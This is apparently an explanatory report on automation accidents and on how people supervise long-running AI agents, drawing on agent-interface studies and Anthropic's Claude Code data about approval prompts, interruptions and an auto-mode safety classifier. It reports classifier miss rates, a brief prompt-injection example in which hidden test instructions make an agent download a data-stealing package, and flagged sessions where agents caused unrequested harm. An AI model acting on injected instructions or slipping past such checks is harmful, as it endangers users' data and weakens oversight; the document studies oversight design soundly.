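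The board had to infer parts of this account because the spacecraft had stopped transmitting and couldn't send its records. A spacecraft engineer at Lockheed Martin, which operated the spacecraft, identified the faulty upload as the likely cause. The inferred sequence of events fits the readings from the last contact, but nobody observed the batteries running down.

### Thirty-four hours off course

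The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston around midday on 9 June 1995, steered by an autopilot that took its position from a GPS receiver. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the antenna cable came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's speed and compass heading and ignores wind and current. Nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect the change, so it kept steering by these estimates.

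The ship ran aground the next evening, about 34 hours later. NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) places the ship about 17 miles from where the officers on watch thought it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

Several settings made the failure hard to see. The receiver could fall back on dead reckoning only because someone had fitted an optional connection and selected its "hybrid" mode. It should also have labelled the positions it sent to the autopilot as coming from satellites or dead reckoning, but the NTSB found that the installers hadn't set it up that way. The fallback was useful because an estimated position is better than none for a few minutes, but without the label the autopilot could keep using it indefinitely.

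An alarm that should have caught the error was set to sound when two position estimates differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver had lost its satellites, both estimates came from the same speed and compass readings, so they agreed even though both were wrong. The ship drifted more than 20 kilometres off course without setting off the alarm. The only signs of the failure on the receiver's otherwise normal display were the letters "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", which the NTSB explains meant that the receiver had no valid satellite position.

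The bridge also had a Loran-C receiver, which determined the ship's position independently of GPS, using radio transmitters on land. The ship drifted an average of about half a mile an hour over the voyage. If the drift was steady, an alarm set to sound when the GPS and Loran-C positions differed by more than a mile would have gone off after about two hours. An officer could have made the same comparison by hand at any time in the following day and a half.

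The crew had other chances to notice the error in the last hours before the grounding. Professional Mariner reports that the master asked about an expected buoy, and the watch told him, wrongly, that they had sighted it. A lookout had also seen high red lights, but nobody told the master. Another lookout then reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the second officer acknowledged the report without acting on it. After the grounding, the crew increased the radar scale and saw the coast of Nantucket about 10 miles away. A Loran-C plot confirmed their position.

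These officers stood a continuous watch and received fresh information, which survey operators don't get between contacts. Their display gave an exact position and the alarm stayed quiet, so the lookouts' reports conflicted with what appeared to be better evidence. Laboratory studies of vigilance test whether people notice a signal, but people on the *Royal Majesty* did notice signals, and these didn't lead anyone to doubt the display.

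### Faults that wait

Four of the six cases involve settings that worked, or seemed to, until conditions changed:

| Case | The setting | How long it caused no visible trouble | Time to act after the first sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Hawk | A descent speed in a taxi route | Probably weeks, from planning to landing | Seconds |
| Mars Global Surveyor | Two corrupted parameters | Five months | Part of a 13-minute contact |
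| *Royal Majesty* | A fallback the autopilot couldn't recognize | Until the cable came loose | About 34 hours |
| Waymo | Requests for confirmation at dark signals | Since early deployment, including smaller outages | Not published |

In each case, the setting determined what to do when something else went wrong. Normal operation rarely tests such settings, so a long run of success is weak evidence that they are correct. Suppose the survey vehicle has a faulty emergency rule, and each day there is a 1 in 200 chance of an event that triggers it. The chance of discovering the fault during a 30-day mission is 1 − 0.995³⁰, or about 14 per cent. The other 86 per cent of missions would end normally, and the team would probably copy the rule into the next one. Simulating the emergency rules for an hour before launch would find more faults than watching the vehicle for a month.

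Interventions can also remain pending and take effect later. Williams describes a US Army ground station that tried to stop the engine of a Shadow, a small uncrewed aircraft, after its automatic landing system failed. The aircraft's antenna was damaged and didn't receive the order, so the order stayed pending in the station's software. When the crew then took control of a second Shadow that was coming in to land, the order shut down that aircraft's engine, and it crashed as well. The crew's screen didn't clearly show that the order was still active, and they had skipped some steps on a checklist. Tying the order to one aircraft would have prevented the second crash, and making it expire quickly, as Herrmann proposes, probably would have too.

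Williams found a similar problem in most of the accidents he reviewed that involved a handover between crews or control stations. The people taking over didn't know how the system was set. On one aircraft, a maintenance worker had switched off the autopilot and forgotten to restore it. The first pilot didn't need it, and the second assumed it was on. Williams suggests making the receiving station match the sending one automatically before a handover can go ahead. That would suit two identical control stations. In most of the survey's 89 handovers, though, a new person takes over the same screen, so a list of every setting changed since that person's last shift would probably help more.

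Displays can be improved in a similar way. An operator needs at least one check that can fail independently of the others. Mars Global Surveyor's readings showed a panel turning freely, and the *Royal Majesty*'s alarm compared two copies of much the same information. More readings from the same source wouldn't have helped in either case. For the survey vehicle, an independent check could compare its estimated position with a satellite fix each time it surfaces. If the two differ by more than the currents can explain, something is wrong even if no alarm has sounded.

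### What accident reports leave out

Investigators start with the damage and work backwards, so they concentrate on the settings and decisions that led to it and have little reason to describe the same settings on days when they worked. Just before the Global Hawk ran off the runway, it had used other parts of its contingency plan to return with a faulty electronics bay and land without trouble. A summary of the accident mentions the taxi speed but can easily leave out the landing.

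*Innovative Development* gives a fuller picture because it covers the whole test programme. Of 37 missions in the demonstration phase, 26 met their objectives in full and five in part. One operator said the designers had expected people to use the aircraft like a "wind-up toy". Air Force operators learned to "trick" the aircraft into photographing unplanned targets during a flight, and users came to value this highly. These interventions show that operators needed a way to change the plan in flight, but accident reports would not have recorded them because they succeeded. However, RAND relied partly on participants' accounts, and participants disagreed about some of the causes.

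The omission can also lead to wrong conclusions about which approach is safer. Suppose that 90 surveys use detailed settings and nine of them end in accidents, while ten surveys use brief settings and two end in accidents. The accident rate is 10 per cent with detailed settings and 20 per cent with brief ones, but nine of the 11 accident reports would describe detailed settings, so a reader might blame the detail. Calculating the rates requires knowing about the 89 uneventful surveys, which nobody investigates.

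Hindsight can make a missed sign seem more obvious than it was. The investigators of the *Royal Majesty* accident knew that "DR" was the most important thing on the screen, but the officers did not know this at the time. If a team responds to each report by adding an alarm for the sign that people missed, the display may become so crowded that nobody notices the next important sign.

Operators' accounts have the opposite bias to accident reports. Waymo reports how many signals its cars crossed but not how many cars stopped, and a team that built a rover planner will naturally report the energy the planner saves. The two biases don't simply cancel out, because the two kinds of record usually cover different systems and count different things.

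A better comparison would ask the same questions about accidents and ordinary missions. After the taxi accident, for example, investigators could have checked ten plans from earlier flights for taxi commands that nobody had validated. If all ten contained them, the aircraft had been at risk for months and had avoided an accident by luck. If none did, something unusual had happened to this plan, and the remedy would be different. Survey teams could make the same comparison with little effort if the interface recorded every settings change and intervention, with the reason for each, on successful missions too.

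## Usage logs and user studies of long-running AI agents

Companies that run AI agents can log every instruction, approval and interruption, so their logs cover the uneventful days that accident investigators have little reason to examine. Most of the published evidence is about coding agents, which write, run and test software for a person who describes the task in ordinary language. However, few of these jobs run for an hour without a pause, and the company that sells the agent usually owns the logs.

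### Setting up and watching a software agent

Suppose the marine institute has its vehicle back and gives an AI agent the raw sonar files. The agent has three days of work to do: removing the noise, joining the survey lines into a map and writing a report. The operator's instructions describe the map and mention a known fault on line 12. The agent replies with a plan, and the operator adds a step to check the tide corrections. Under the permission rules, the agent can read any file and write to a working folder, must ask before sending anything outside the institute, and cannot delete the originals. While the agent works, a progress view shows its current step, and approval prompts appear when the rules require them. The operator can pause the agent, send a correction or do a step by hand.

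*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype with most of these controls. The agent browses the web, runs code and handles files. It asks a question if a request is unclear, then lists its planned steps in ordinary language. The user can edit this plan and must approve it before work starts. Plans written as code could be more complicated, but fewer users could check them. During the work, the user can take over the agent's browser and hand it back. The agent asks for help only after its own attempts have failed, and the user must also approve any new plan.

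Magentic-UI's developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. A button click could be harmless or make a purchase, so a separate language model judges whether each one needs approval.

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 publicly available agent systems and found six recurring designs:

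| Design | What the operator can do | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning, plans and actions | Follow the work step by step, live or afterwards | The stated reasons may not be the real ones, and too much detail overwhelms people |
| Interruption and takeover | Stop the agent, or do a step by hand | An action may already be half finished |
| Watch mode | Supervise directly while the agent uses a sensitive site, such as a bank's | People who are supposed to watch may not pay attention |
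| Custom rules | Decide in advance what needs approval | A rule may be ambiguous |
| Editable memory | Correct what the agent has stored about the user | Developers can bury the controls in a menu |
| Visible sandbox | See that the agent is working in an isolated environment | Few systems show whether the isolation still holds |

The last three designs suit a three-day job best, because the operator can set them up before going home. The first three depend on someone watching the screen, although a record of the agent's actions is also useful the next morning.

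Feng and colleagues catalogued what the screens offer but did not test how well people use them. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. The institute's agent has such a button, but nobody is there to press it at night.

### Planning first or correcting later

Mozannar and colleagues expected an editable plan to move the user's effort to the start of a task, where it might prevent more work later. In their example, an agent asked to buy a laptop charger plans to search Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's site sells the official charger and can say so before the agent wastes time. The researchers tested Magentic-UI with simulated users and ran qualitative studies with real ones. Qualitative studies can't measure how many later corrections an editable plan saves, though they can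 show how people use it.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a controlled experiment on user involvement in planning and in execution. The 248 participants worked with an agent built on GPT-3.5, an older language model, on six simulated tasks such as paying a credit card bill, booking a repair and planning a trip to Japan. In the first condition, the agent planned and acted alone. In the second, users could edit its plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. In the third, they checked each action and could approve it, comment on it or replace it. In the fourth, they did both.

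Involvement in both planning and execution helped users repair poor plans and fix errors, which improved the results. But it took considerable mental effort and made users less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks it made the plan worse. It also didn't make users better at judging when to trust the agent. He and colleagues suspect that plausible plans misled users. They conclude that the agent works well when it has a good plan and users get involved where necessary during execution.

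The plan format may explain some of the damage. The software turned each main step into exactly one action, so a step that described two actions could lose one and spoil the plan, even if any person would understand the step. Three of the six tasks also began with a correct plan, which left little for an editor to improve. The value of editing therefore depends on how often the agent's plans are wrong, and newer models probably write better plans than GPT-3.5 did.

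Each task took only a few actions (four for the credit card bill), so a better plan could prevent only a few later corrections, whereas on a three-day job one early mistake could affect hundreds of steps. The participants also had to act on somebody else's intentions. One task was a request for flights to Amsterdam and back tomorrow that mentioned an important meeting next Wednesday. A real traveller would know whether the dates were a mistake, but the participants could only take the request as written.

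*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) dealt with this problem by changing the criteria for a correct answer when a user changed the task. Twelve employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI to supervise three tasks at once, in sessions lasting an hour in total. This was an exploratory study of how people check an agent's work, so it didn't compare planning with later correction either.

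Researchers could make that comparison by giving two groups the same three-day job and the same total operator time. One group would have to spend half an hour on the plan, while the other would start the job after five minutes of planning and keep the remaining time for corrections.

### Finding out what an agent did

An operator who comes back in the morning has to understand what the agents did overnight before deciding whether to step in. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested a display meant to make this quicker. The display draws each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. Each desk has the agent's files and commands, a feed of its actions, and a timeline of how it spent its time.

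Eight people examined the records of two research tasks that an agent had finished, one in AgentGUI and the other in the agent software's standard dashboard. They answered 14 or 15 questions about each record, such as where the time went or what files the agent produced. They took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard (p = 0.023), a difference of about 13 minutes per record. They answered 93 per cent of the questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80 per cent with the dashboard (p = 0.031), although one very low score with the dashboard accounts for some of the difference.

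The researchers calculated the p-values by reversing the signs of people's differences in every possible combination. Eight people give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and p = 0.023 means that six of those combinations produced an average difference at least as large as the real one. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but eight fairly similar people are too few to show how large it would be for other users.

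The researchers supplied the questions and told participants where to find the relevant information. An operator looking at a faulty map wouldn't have that help, and the hardest part might be working out what to ask. The participants also couldn't change what the agent did, so the study measured how fast people read a record rather than how well they supervise.

AgentGUI can also have a second AI model check an agent's work and send it back with corrections. In a preliminary test of this feature, small models had to produce 15 files from a synthetic patient's records. If any file was missing, a larger model audited the work and gave feedback once. Each small model made 50 attempts:

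| Size of the small model (billions of parameters) | Completion before the audit | Completion after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10% | 26% |
| 2 | 54% | 70% |
| 4 | 44% | 78% |
| 9 | 92% | 98% |

Zhao and colleagues describe this as preventing drift, but the scoring software checked only whether the files existed, not whether their contents were right. The largest gain, 34 percentage points, probably came from correcting one recurring error. The 4-billion-parameter model tended to save files to addresses that its sandbox rejected, and the audit prompted it to try again. A fixed reminder to check for all 15 files might have worked nearly as well, but the researchers didn't test one. The results also don't show how much the feature would help a much more capable model, which would presumably make fewer such mistakes.

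### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's AI model, Claude, many through its coding agent, Claude Code. The company has a commercial interest in showing that people can safely leave Claude to work. It also had Claude classify much of the data because its privacy rules prevented staff from reading the conversations.

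Claude Code's default settings at the time required users to approve each action, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* specifies as every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Users could instead approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 per cent of their sessions, while those who had reached 750 did it in more than 40 per cent.

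Experienced users also interrupted more. Anthropic counts a turn from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. People with around ten sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users about 9 per cent. Anthropic concludes that people stop approving each action and instead monitor the work and step in when necessary. That would be a move from management by consent to management by exception.

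Even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of turns run without interrupting, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Most turns are short enough to watch from start to finish, with a median of about 45 seconds. Only one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes in early January 2026. That threshold had been less than 25 minutes three months earlier, and it later fell slightly from its January level. These figures therefore describe people who are mostly at their desks, not operators who leave an agent alone overnight.

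### Other explanations for the trend

The users who reached 750 sessions are an unusual group. Anthropic's comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the company published its analysis on 18 February 2026, so these users had averaged about five sessions a day. People who trusted the agent from the start may have been more likely to keep using it.

Suppose 100 people sign up. Twenty use full auto-approval in 80 per cent of their sessions and the other 80 use it in 5 per cent, so the average is 20 per cent. If ten of the first group and eight of the second reach 750 sessions, the average among those who remain is about 47 per cent, although nobody has changed their habits.

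Harder tasks could explain both trends. They have more steps, which makes approving each one tedious, and they need more correction. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may be attempting harder work, and it found more interruptions on complex tasks. It also acknowledges the effect of the default settings. Some new users may want auto-approval from the first day but take weeks to find it.

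Auto-approval could also account for part of the rise in interruptions. A user who sees a bad command in an approval prompt can refuse it there, but with auto-approval the user has to interrupt to stop it. Anthropic also counts interruptions per turn, so the rate could rise even if users interrupted less often per hour. If a new user's turns averaged one minute and an experienced user's averaged three, interrupting 5 per cent of turns would mean three interruptions an hour for the new user, while 9 per cent would mean 1.8 for the experienced one.

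The two averages also don't show that the same people both use auto-approval and interrupt often. Some experienced users may approve everything without looking, while others check each action and interrupt often. Anthropic could test its interpretation by following the same people over time on similar tasks and reporting how often they interrupt sessions where they use auto-approval. A move towards management by exception is plausible, but the published figures can't show how much of the increase comes from people changing how they supervise.

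Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Among experienced customers, however, Anthropic regards more interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. Both a fall and a rise in interventions may be good signs, so a count of interventions is a poor measure of supervision by itself.

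### Why the work stops

On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic also had Claude sort samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by cause, and these were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
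|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue by themselves | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
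| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they had asked for | 5% |

Better preparation could probably prevent many of the stops for vague requests and missing access, which together make up a quarter of the total. Stops to choose between approaches are harder to predict, because some users have no preference until they see the options. Only 5 per cent of interruptions came from people changing their requirements, but that share might be larger on a job lasting several days, where priorities have more time to change.

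Stopping causes little delay when the user is at the screen. If the sonar agent needs a password at seven in the evening, after the operator has left, it may lose the whole night. Before the operator leaves, the agent could test its access to every file and service in the plan and ask any questions it can foresee. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions, and its figures do not include the times when Claude should have asked but didn't.

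### What approval prompts catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. An earlier figure, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, was 93 per cent. A high approval rate is consistent with careful reading, since most commands are safe. The increase could mean that Claude proposed fewer bad commands, that users paid less attention, or both.

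Anthropic paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. They worked on a coding task in an environment built for the study, and at some point the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

The same commands also went to auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89 per cent. People caught only six of the 116 it missed, so a person checking after the classifier would have raised the total to 943.

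The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, because they weren't working on their own projects and had no files to lose. Their 13.6 per cent may therefore be too low for someone protecting three years of research data. The decline over a session is also hard to interpret if people who clicked quickly got through more prompts. But other data suggest that many users find the prompts a nuisance. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent have either told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands or used a mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. Choosing "Don't ask again" has a lasting effect, but a user can do it with one click while trying to get rid of a prompt.

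Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of its permission requests. Anthropic sees this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely. It could also mean that plans involve more matters of taste, or that users reject a plan just to add a detail. Whatever the reason, users change plans far more often than permission requests, which is some evidence for asking people to make one substantial decision at the start instead of many small ones later.

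Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and some may have chosen manual approval because their work was risky. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common harm was in each mode overall.

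### Every step, or only the risky ones

The best argument for having a person approve every step is that nobody can list all the dangerous actions in advance. Some steps are also safe separately but harmful together. The sonar agent might delete a backup to free space, which is safe while the original exists, and later overwrite the original, which would have been safe if the backup still existed. A person who saw both requests might notice the problem. Approving each step also teaches new users how the agent works and records who allowed what. It suits short jobs where a mistake would be serious, and Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

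The argument for matching approval to risk and reversibility starts with people's limited attention. Suppose the sonar job involves 2,000 actions. Approving them all at five seconds each would take 2.8 hours, and the operator would have seen 50 prompts within the first five minutes. Anthropic estimates that about 0.8 per cent of the actions agents take through its public programming service are irreversible. At that rate, 16 of the job's actions would be irreversible, and the operator could review them all in 16 minutes at a minute each.

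Inattention also changes the earlier rule for when a system should ask, p × L > c. If the operator catches only 13.6 per cent of mistakes, the expected loss must be about seven times as large to justify a prompt, and at 5 per cent it must be 20 times as large. Removing routine prompts can therefore make the remaining ones more useful, if people then read them more carefully.

Singapore takes this approach in its official guidance on AI agents, asking organizations to require human approval at significant checkpoints, including high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. Advocates of graduated autonomy would also relax the requirements as an agent proves reliable. For example, after a week of success, the institute might let its agent rename files without asking but still require approval before it publishes the map.

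Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would prefer rules that focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. The company benefits from fewer interruptions, but its experiment supports its claim about approvals. Making sure that people can intervene is harder on a long job, because the operator may be asleep when the agent goes wrong.

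In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for many Claude Code users. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as under the old default. This doesn't show that neglect time has increased, because neglect time depends on how long the work stays acceptable. Removing most of the prompts would lengthen the time between interruptions even if the quality of the work fell.

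The classifier also makes mistakes. If it had an 89 per cent chance of catching each dangerous action, an agent that attempted 20 of them over a month would have about a 90 per cent chance of getting at least one through. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. He worries especially about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. For example, the instructions for running a test might tell the agent to download a package that secretly sends out the user's data. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

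For the sonar job, the institute could give the agent copies of the files and no internet connection. This takes some setup, but it protects the originals even if every later check fails or nobody is awake. The agent would still need a person to publish the finished map.

Auto mode can also leave work waiting for a person. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. A user at the screen can respond quickly, but if this happens overnight on an unattended job, the work could stop until the operator arrives.
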